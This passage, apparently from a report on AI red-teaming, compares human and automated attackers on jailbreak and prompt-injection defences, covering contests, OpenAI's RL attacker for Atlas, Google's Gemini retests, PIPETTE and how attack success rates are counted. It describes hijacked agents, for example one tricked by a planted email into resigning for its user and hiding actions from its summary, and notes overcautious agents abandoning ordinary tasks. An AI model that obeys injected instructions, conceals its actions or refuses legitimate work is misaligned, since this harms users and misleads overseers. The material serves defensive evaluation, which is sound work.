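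Davies calls time a rough measure, and the time an attack takes depends on what attackers already know. Breaking the older model took 10 minutes partly because someone else had already found the jailbreak. Similarly, UK AISI's automated search took months to develop, but someone with a working copy might need very little time to attack the next classifier. The number of expert hours needed to break a guardrail can therefore fall sharply even if the guardrail hasn't changed.

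The measured effort behind an attack also depends on whose hours are counted. For the production version of Constitutional Classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues report 30 hours for the one high-risk attack and 1,736 hours for all participants combined. The 30 hours is an estimate of how long a successful attacker worked. A company that wants one such attack from a crowd of testers would have to pay for something closer to 1,736 hours, because it cannot know in advance who will succeed.

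### Twelve published defences

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested human and automated attackers under more similar conditions in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

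Nasr and colleagues wanted human attackers because skilled people have often broken language models' defences where the standard algorithms failed. In earlier research on image classifiers, algorithms that needed little computation broke defences far better than people could, and many researchers expected the same for language models. Attacks on language proved harder to automate. An algorithm can adjust an image by tiny amounts and measure the effect, but changing even one word of text can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably.

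The team used several kinds of automated attack and picked whichever seemed most promising for each defence. Only one, a search program, can be compared with the human attackers. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts based on the target's responses, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. The program could send up to 800 queries per scenario. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. They faced only some of the twelve defences, and each one they faced was meant to stop prompt injection.

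Both groups worked in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office or travel tasks and may come across hidden instructions. The table compares one of AgentDojo's built-in set of fixed attacks with the search program on two of the models tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
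| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks which text the agent should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and checks whether it still takes the same actions. The other four defences are classifiers that look for injected instructions.

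The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in three quarters of the undefended cases. Testing with only the fixed attack would have made the model look safe.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defences that only add or rearrange text protect no better than no defence. That seems slightly too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, though results varied a good deal between runs. PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from about 74% to 39%.

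#### Where people did better

People and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 20 (69%). People also needed fewer queries. The best participant used as few as 50, while the program could use 800.

This comparison favors the human attackers, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and only one had to succeed. The program had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped it significantly, and found that its progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

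The gap almost disappears when the program is compared with individuals instead of the whole crowd. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, since people put more effort into some scenarios than others. On this evidence, an expert was about as good as a 2025 search program, and the crowd's advantage came largely from its size and variety.

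The contest paid about $500 in prizes per challenge, and entrants who won nothing worked unpaid. Most attempts failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, 0.4% of submissions succeeded with the model's reasoning on and 0.0% with it off. Nasr and colleagues report that competitors beat every challenge, so the 0.0% must be a small number rounded to zero. A company could therefore truthfully report from the same contest either that almost no submissions succeeded or that competitors beat every challenge.

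The program had the advantage when it could use technical knowledge. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. Once the researchers told it exactly how MELON worked, its success rate rose to 95%. They could repeat such a test after every change to a defence, whereas repeating a prize contest that often would be expensive.

Automated attackers also exploit flaws in how they are graded. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one that earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times. This took advantage of a known habit of language models and wasn't a useful test of the defence, so the researchers checked the reported successes by hand. The human contest needed people to review results too, because the automatic judge made mistakes and competitors appealed.

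### The Gray Swan contest

In late 2025 Gray Swan ran a three-week prompt injection contest. Its partners included UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, at less than $5 in prize money per successful attack.

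The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final message. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program usually checked the action, and an AI judge scored the final message.

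All 13 models failed at least some of the time. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successful attacks.

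Anthropic, whose models ranked best, had proposed the contest and advised on its design, but Gray Swan reduced the scope for bias by hiding the models' names from competitors. The conditions also differed from those of a commercial product. Competitors had an easier task than real attackers because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers switched off any extra classifiers that the companies normally run, and most models ran without written reasoning. The percentages therefore apply to the models alone and shouldn't be used to estimate how often attacks on deployed agents succeed.

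#### Attacks that worked on other models

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 original models and two others. Attacks that had beaten strong models often also worked on weak ones. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. But none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

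An automated attacker trained only on weak targets may therefore learn tricks that don't work on strong ones. The result also means that defenders can expect a successful attack on the best-protected model to threaten most others. Many attacks failed, though, when the researchers tried them again on the model they had originally beaten, which suggests that one attempt per attack gives a noisy result.

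Some competitors found attacks that needed only small changes to work in other scenarios or on other models. The most successful family contained 63 nearly identical attacks by one person, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other families also came from one person each. A few people with good ideas therefore had a large effect on the results, much as the successful entrants did in Anthropic's contest.

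General capability explained little of the difference between models. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's score on a difficult science exam and its resistance to prompt injection, and with so few models the correlation could be due to chance. Davies likewise credits targeted investment for most of the improvement in safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues had found a stronger link between capability and resistance, but they tested more models and studied jailbreaks instead of prompt injection.

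CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests are especially valuable once models can resist the attacks in known test sets. Gray Swan turned the contest's 2,679 attacks into a benchmark for later automated tests and shared the full data with CAISI and UK AISI. Because the benchmark will lose value as developers train against it, Dziemian and colleagues plan regular new contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

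### Whether AI systems can enter the new arena

Gray Swan relaunched its public Arena in October 2026 with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the contest targets the harnesses of real products, which should bring the results closer to actual use.

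Kahn reports that the rules require that "a human participant drives each AI agent being tested" and that Gray Swan bars anyone it catches ignoring a misbehaving agent. This appears to rule out an AI system competing by itself. Whether a person may use an AI model to write attacks is less clear, since the rule as Kahn describes it concerns the agents under test. If competitors may do so, future results will be hard to interpret as a measure of human skill unless Gray Swan also records what help each person had.

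The people such contests depend on may also be getting scarcer. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test frontier models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000, but Fredrikson said keeping members engaged takes a lot of work. The new Arena offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, partly to attract newcomers.

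### What each kind of attacker missed

Misses can be counted directly only in the 29 shared scenarios. The human crowd succeeded in every one of these where the search program did, and in nine more. More runs or a newer model might have narrowed that gap.

The program found a kind of attack on Constitutional Classifiers that the contest's winners had not used. In the example that Davies and colleagues publish from a simpler test system, the program adds what looks like random words and characters, which a person would be unlikely to write. The winners' codes and role-play are easier for a defender to understand and to describe in new training examples. But the attacks came from different tests, so nobody knows whether the contestants could have beaten the later version, or whether the program would have beaten the earlier one more cheaply.

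The two kinds of attacker also overlap more than their separate results suggest. UK AISI's program relied on a human jailbreak for part of its attack, and the experts who broke the two-stage classifiers used automated tools. At least for the best-defended systems, the most realistic attacker may combine human and automated methods.

| Defence | Attacker | Budget | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
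| Constitutional Classifiers, February 2025 | 339 people | About 3,700 hours and over 300,000 chats; $55,000 in prizes | One universal jailbreak, using readable techniques |
| Constitutional Classifiers, production version | People in a bounty programme | 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts | One high-risk attack; no universal jailbreak |
| Constitutional Classifiers, November 2025 | UK AISI's search program, with a human jailbreak for the model | 660,000 queries and $330, after months of development | Universal jailbreak; average score 25.5%, or 68% with simple follow-up |
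| GPT-5's input classifier, November 2025 | UK AISI's search program, with a human jailbreak for the model | 800,000 queries and $210, after months of development | Universal jailbreak; average score 75.6% |
| Published defences, 29 shared scenarios | Contest participants together | Share of a $20,000 contest with over 500 entrants | Success in all 29, including nine that the program missed |
| Published defences, 29 shared scenarios | Search program of Nasr and colleagues | One run of up to 800 queries per scenario | Success in 20; none that people missed |
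| 13 AI models acting as agents, extra classifiers off | 464 people | About 272,000 attempts; $40,000 in prizes | 8,648 successes; 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

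## How AI developers use automated attackers before and after release

When testers find a weakness, an AI developer can repair it and test again. The usual repair is adversarial training, in which the developer collects attacks that worked and trains the model to respond properly to them. Automated attackers can supply thousands of training examples for this. But the repaired model may resist only the attacks in its training data, and even a large collection of attacks may exploit only a few distinct weaknesses.

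### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. In December 2025 OpenAI updated the agent because its own automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the attacker works.

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. OpenAI doesn't give its reward formula, but RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published attackers trained by reinforcement learning, use a simple one. For each goal, the attacker writes a group of candidate injections. A candidate earns a reward r of 1 if the target carries out the hidden instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The training program then gives each candidate a score,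 called its advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight candidates succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes text like the two successes more likely. The basic formula gives the same reward to a new trick and to one the attacker has already used a thousand times.

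When a harmful task takes dozens of steps, knowing only whether an attack succeeded gives the attacker little information about how to improve it. OpenAI therefore lets its attacker test injections in a simulator while it is still planning. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection, then returns everything the agent did and the reasoning behind it. This could show, for example, that the agent noticed the injection and dismissed it as suspicious. The attacker can revise the injection and rerun the simulation several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning.

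In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, resigns on the user's behalf and never writes the reply. OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that were missing from OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign and from outside reports. OpenAI doesn't say whether the human testers found anything that the attacker missed.

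OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed. The agent learns to ignore the injection and continue with the user's task. OpenAI released one of these versions to all Atlas users in the December update. It can also use the records of successful attacks to find problems outside the model, such as gaps in monitoring. OpenAI can also add techniques that it sees real attackers using.

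The post doesn't report the attack budget or the success rates before and after the update. It is good evidence that the attacker found a real weakness, but it doesn't show how much harder the agent became to hijack. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. It has since trained a stronger attacker, GPT-Red.

### Google's retest of Gemini

Google DeepMind had published numbers in May 2025 for a similar cycle. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of automated attacks that Google runs continuously against successive versions of Gemini. Google's testers found the first successful injections by hand before automating the work.

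In the published tests, a made-up conversation contains private information, such as a passport number. The user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event that contains a hidden instruction from the attacker to pass the information on. The attacker doesn't know the conversation or the passport number, so a single attack text has to work across many conversations. The testers develop the text on one set of conversations and measure its success on another. A program counts an attack as successful only if Gemini calls the right function with the right data.

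Google used three methods to search for attack texts:

- TAP needed a new scorer here, because Gemini either makes the function call or doesn't. Google scored each attempt by edit distance, the number of changes that would turn Gemini's output into the call the attacker wanted. An attempt that produced the right call with the wrong data therefore earned partial credit.
- Actor-Critic uses one model to write attacks and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini assigns to the desired call.
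- Beam Search adds random pieces of text to a plain request and keeps those that raise the same probability.

Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, at least one method succeeded in over 70% of conversations in every setting, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

Google built its training data with a fourth method, which uses successful attacks as examples to generate thousands of variations in different styles and situations. To get correct responses for the model to learn from, Google ran the model on these attacks with an added warning about private information, kept the responses where the attack failed, and filtered them with a classifier. It then trained Gemini 2.5 on the results and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tools but not the calendar tools, so the calendar tests show whether the training also works for tools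 it didn't cover.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. This is a drop of 47 percentage points, or slightly more than half, although Shi and colleagues describe it as a reduction of approximately 47%. The training worked best against attacks that use random text. TAP, which writes ordinary language, still succeeded almost every time in the calendar tests.

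These figures come from attacks that Google developed against Gemini 2.5 itself. Google had first replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate dropped from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. A retest with old attacks mostly measures whether the patch covers those attacks, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

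Old attacks are still worth including in a retest. Google also tested eight added defences on Gemini 2.0 against three attack methods each. In eight of the 24 combinations, attacks developed without the defence did better than attacks developed against it. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give an automated attack search confusing feedback without making the model much safer.

One of those defences was a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text. When Google added it to Gemini 2.5, TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had limited TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this case it protected against TAP far more than the training did. But the warning would be awkward in a real product, because users sometimes want an agent to share their private information.

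### A larger collection and a weaker defence

A November 2026 study by He, Wang and colleagues, in *PIPETTE*, suggests that the number of working attacks an automated attacker finds is a poor guide to how useful those attacks will be as training data.

The researchers ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 practice tasks against two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They kept every injection that worked and retrained the models on each collection, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the steps it would have taken without the injection. Reinforcement learning lets the model attempt the user's task and rewards it for finishing without following the injection.

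They then tested the retrained agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark Nasr and colleagues also used, with three attacks that were not used in the training. One was fixed, and the other two were search programs that could make about 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. PIPETTE is the researchers' own attacker.

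| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks collected on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Tasks hijacked after supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Attacks collected on Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Tasks hijacked after supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |

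PISmith broke into 68.75% of the practice tasks on Qwen3-4B, about twice RL-Hammer's 33.39%. *PISmith* (2026) also reports a 95% success rate against GPT-5-nano, where every fixed attack failed. Yet agents trained on PISmith's larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack than agents trained on RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons.

Zorz (2026) reported the result in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, for the security news site Help Net Security, and pointed out that the test was small and unusually hard. The researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Three of the four gaps between RL-Hammer and PISmith are only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The fourth, for Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, is large, at eight tasks. The comparison also involves two trained agents,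 so it doesn't show that training on PISmith's attacks was worse than no training.

PIPETTE's results are stronger evidence. It collected the most attacks of the three and still produced the most resistant agent in all four cases, so a large collection is not a disadvantage in itself. What the attacks have in common probably matters more.

### Why distinct weaknesses matter more than raw counts

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to reuse the first trick that works, which researchers call mode collapse. For example, it might tell the agent in task after task that the user's request is already complete. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to encourage variety, but these features target the wording of attacks. RL-Hammer's developers found that the attacker could earn its variety reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text in front of the same trick.

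Suppose an automated test gets the online shop's chatbot to make 1,500 forbidden refund promises, 1,400 of them by mentioning a bereavement and the other 100 through five different weaknesses. Training the chatbot to handle bereavement properly would remove 93% of the successes but leave five of the six weaknesses, and a real attacker needs only one. The raw counts still help the shop decide what to fix first, since a trick that worked 1,400 times is probably easy to find.

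He and colleagues sort attacks by strategy, meaning how an injection draws the agent away from the user's task. Sorting them by wording wouldn't reveal the six weaknesses, because two injections can use the same trick with hardly any words in common, and names and account numbers can make unrelated attacks look alike.

They first have a language model read each successful injection and explain how it works, without the details of the particular task. One injection may combine several strategies and get several explanations. A second program turns each explanation into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that explanations with similar meanings get similar vectors. The method then looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the explanations, by finding the D and Γ that minimise:

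½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X holds the vectors for the explanations, D holds the basic strategies, and Γ holds the weight of each strategy in each explanation. The first term grows when the strategies reproduce the explanations badly. The second, weighted by α, grows when an explanation combines many strategies. Finally, a language model gives each strategy a name and description, and the program merges near-duplicates.

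When the attacker finds another injection that works, a language model grades how fully the known strategies explain it. The result is an explainability score from 0 to 1, where a score near 1 means a repeat. PIPETTE adds a second reward to the usual one for success:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

A successful injection with a score of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed injection earns nothing, so the attacker can't earn a reward by writing nonsense. The program regularly rebuilds its set of strategies and keeps the old ones, to keep the attacker from repeating each new discovery or returning to an earlier strategy.

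The researchers also used the score to check how well each collection covered a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's coverage levelled off near 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving early in training, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. The score relies on language models' judgement, and the researchers had trained PIPETTE with a reward based on the same kind of score. The hijacking results are more convincing because they don't depend on this score.

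Training can also make an agent too cautious. An agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious will resist most injections but be of little use. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training, but only 15% after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks. PIPETTE reduces this problem with a training method that scores individual words. For each word the agent writes, the program compares how likely that word would be under an instruction to ignore the injection and under an instruction to obey it. Words that fit the first case score higher. With this method, both small models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before training.

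Agents trained with the complete PIPETTE system resisted persistent attacks well. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger search program succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 tasks before training and 10% afterwards. But the attacking model had only four billion parameters, and the researchers gave it no information about the defence. Nasr and colleagues' search program did better when it was given details of how a defence worked, and the same might happen here.

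### Toolkits that run the tests

Companies without their own research teams can use ready-made toolkits. Microsoft's PyRIT runs conversations with a target and scores the replies. NVIDIA's Garak scans a model for many kinds of failure, including prompt injection and bias. Promptfoo lets users describe their tests in a configuration file and grades the answers automatically. OpenAI, whose own models are among those people test, has bought Promptfoo.

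Someone still has to choose the attacks, set them up and interpret the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that the security company Dreadnode built to do this work. The user explains in ordinary language what to test, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt (such as translating or encoding it) and 130 scorers. It then runs the attacks, rates the severity of each finding and writes a report. The user can give further instructions, such as to concentrate on attacks that partly succeeded.

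In a trial on Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025, the agent had an attack success rate of about 85% with no human-written code. The attack with the highest severity score got the model to adopt the role of a safety researcher. Dheekonda and colleagues say the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, which sells such tools, so an independent trial would be more persuasive. The 85% rate is also weak evidence of how the agent would perform against better-defended models, because the trial mainly used TAP, an attack method from 2023.

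Agents like this could make the problem of duplicate findings worse. Combining each attack method with a single transformation already gives more than 20,000 possibilities, many of which would probably exploit the same weakness. A client who receives a long list of findings should ask how many separate fixes they require.

### What the developers disclose

Developers report some of their automated tests in system cards, and Anthropic's cards give figures for several kinds of agent. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by where the agent works, how many attempts the attacker had and whether extra safeguards were on. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises results for Claude Mythos Preview, Digital Applied (2026) quotes the card for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the one for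 Claude Opus 5. The table lists these alongside accounts from Google and OpenAI.

| System tested | Attack and budget | Reported success | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, email and calendar | Three search methods; 1,560 to 12,519 queries to develop each successful attack text; a program checked the function call | 0% to 94.6% without added defences; 6.2% for TAP in the calendar test with a warning | Shi and colleagues |
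| ChatGPT Atlas agent | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning, with access to the agent's reasoning; budget not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 1 attempt | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards; 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
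| Mythos Preview, 19 scenarios from Gray Swan | 1 attempt | 0.1% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Fable 5, coding | Adaptive attacks; 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Opus 4.6's results varied so much by setting that a single headline rate could be misleading. The model resisted every attack in one setting and failed in most cases in another. Safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time. The number of test scenarios may also have been small, since 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 successes out of 14.

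Later models did much better. On Gray Swan's 19 scenarios, a single attack succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview. In July 2026, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. It is harder to tell how much of this improvement would hold against new attacks, since Gemini 2.5 also looked strong until Google developed attacks specifically for it.

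A card is therefore more useful when it separates fixed tests from adaptive ones and human testers from programs. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra makes some of these distinctions, and Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on outside red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty. The unit of counting also matters. If Fable 5's 0.41% is a share of attempts, 200 attempts per scenario would produce 0.8 successes on average, so a determined attacker might still succeed in many scenarios.

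Readers also need to know which guardrails were on during a test. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models, and that the safety instructions on the claude.ai website improved the results. Customers who build their own products on the model may not have those instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Test results therefore apply to both products only if the underlying model was tested alone.

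Even when a company documents an attack success rate well, readers can't tell what it would have done if the rate had been higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the biology tests in the card for those models. Anthropic concluded that the results did not cross its next risk threshold, and he wants it to specify what results would have. For automated attacks, a developer could state before the test what success rate would delay a release.

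## When two attack success rates can be compared

A developer that commits to delaying a model's release if its attack success rate exceeds some threshold needs that rate to mean the same thing for every model it tests, but published rates often don't. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and four colleagues at Microsoft argue that researchers regularly conclude that one model is safer than another, or one attack stronger, from numbers that can't support the conclusion. The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted their work in 2025 as a position paper, which mainly argues for a view, but they also reran several published experiments.

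### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a comparison from medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors use these figures to estimate how future patients would do. If the 65% were instead the share alive after two years, the two figures would measure survival over different periods, and enrolling more patients wouldn't make them comparable.

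A rate from a red-teaming exercise is also an estimate. To pin down what it estimates, the tester needs a threat model, which Chouldechova and colleagues define more fully than security teams usually do. It has three parts:

- The success criterion specifies exactly which answers count as a success.
- The distribution of goals specifies which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up.
- The conditions cover everything else that affects the outcome, such as the attacker's method, information and budget.

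The true rate is the probability that an attack under those conditions meets a goal drawn from that distribution. Testers never observe it directly, so they use a sample of requests in place of the distribution and a judge in place of the criterion. The online shop from earlier might care about any refund promise that a court would enforce, across all the requests its customers make, but its test uses forty invented requests and an AI model that looks for promises.

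Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a sound comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two true rates are alike enough for a comparison to make sense. The second, measurement validity, is that each observed rate accurately measures its true rate.

Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee that two attack success rates can be compared. If a developer has trained its new model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures what it measured on the old model. The procedures also don't have to be identical for the rates to be comparable. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs prompts in both English and French, but it can apply one definition of toxicity to both.

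These requirements apply only to rates. If a red team sets out to find one serious failure and succeeds, the result is useful even without a rate.

### How extra attempts raise the rate

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. A model that refuses a request 99 times out of 100 will therefore almost certainly comply at some point if the attacker keeps asking.

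The number 392 comes from a 2023 paper in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from that year. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses gradients to search for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a request. Their own method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They reported that GCG succeeded on 31% of requests and their own method on 89%.

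For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search on each request and took one answer, using the final string. For their own method, they took eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to mark. Chouldechova and colleagues found that letting the judge pick directly made only a modest difference, so the 89% is close to the share of requests on which at least one of 392 answers succeeded. The 31% is the share on which a single answer succeeded. The method with the higher figure may still be better, but these numbers don't show that. Judging the answers to 392 of the strings that GCG tried during its search would have been a fairer test.

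#### Why single-attempt rates don't convert

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the settings mattered. They used the same 100 requests on two sizes of Llama 2, but took 49 answers to each request at every setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% at nearly every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

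This can happen because the average doesn't show how success is spread over the requests. Two models could each comply with 20% of single attempts on 100 requests. If one always complies with 20 of the requests and never with the other 80, its rate after 49 attempts is still 20%. If the other complies with every request one time in five, its rate after 49 attempts is above 99.9%. Making the settings more random moved Llama 2 towards the second pattern. Many requests that had almost no chance of success on a single attempt gained a small chance, which became large over 49 attempts.

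A reader can't convert a single-attempt rate into a rate for a persistent attacker without the results for each goal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests on new models, defines its rate as the "chance of a break within one attempt". In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% on its test of safeguards against chemical misuse. For an attacker with 50 independent attempts at each goal, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate could stay at 1.4%, if attempts always succeed on a few goals and never on the rest, or rise to about 51%, if every goal is equally vulnerable.

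#### Asking again as a baseline

Repeated attempts can also make an elaborate attack seem more effective than it is. Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, counting a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked. As a baseline, they sent each unmodified request once. On Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in their study, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best jailbreak on 88%.

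Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to that model 50 times each, at a very random sampling setting, and succeeded on 83%. Most of the other jailbreaks on Llama 2 had scored below 60%. The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Very random settings can also produce garbled text, which judges sometimes misread as harmful, so the 83% may be somewhat too high. Still, much of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage over the baseline probably came from having 50 attempts instead of one. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting the best of K attempts show that the attack beats K plain repeats of the request.

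The single-attempt rate is closer to the risk from someone who asks once and gives up, and the best-of-many rate to the risk from someone who keeps trying. The 97.14% figure from the *Nature Communications* experiment is a best-of-many rate with 360 chances per request, so it can't be compared directly with a single-attempt rate.

Rates also differ in whether the attacker may change methods between requests. If three attack templates each work on a different 30 of 100 requests, an attacker who can pick a template for each request succeeds on 90, while one who must use the same template throughout succeeds on 30. Researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both figures. Rates also depend on whether the tester measured success on the requests used to develop the attack, which makes the attack look more effective than it is, or on new ones, as Google did with Gemini.

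Chouldechova and colleagues often could not tell from a publication how its attack success rate was calculated, and the released code often left out the calculation. Correcting a rate usually requires a record of every attempt. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

### Requests that aren't harmful

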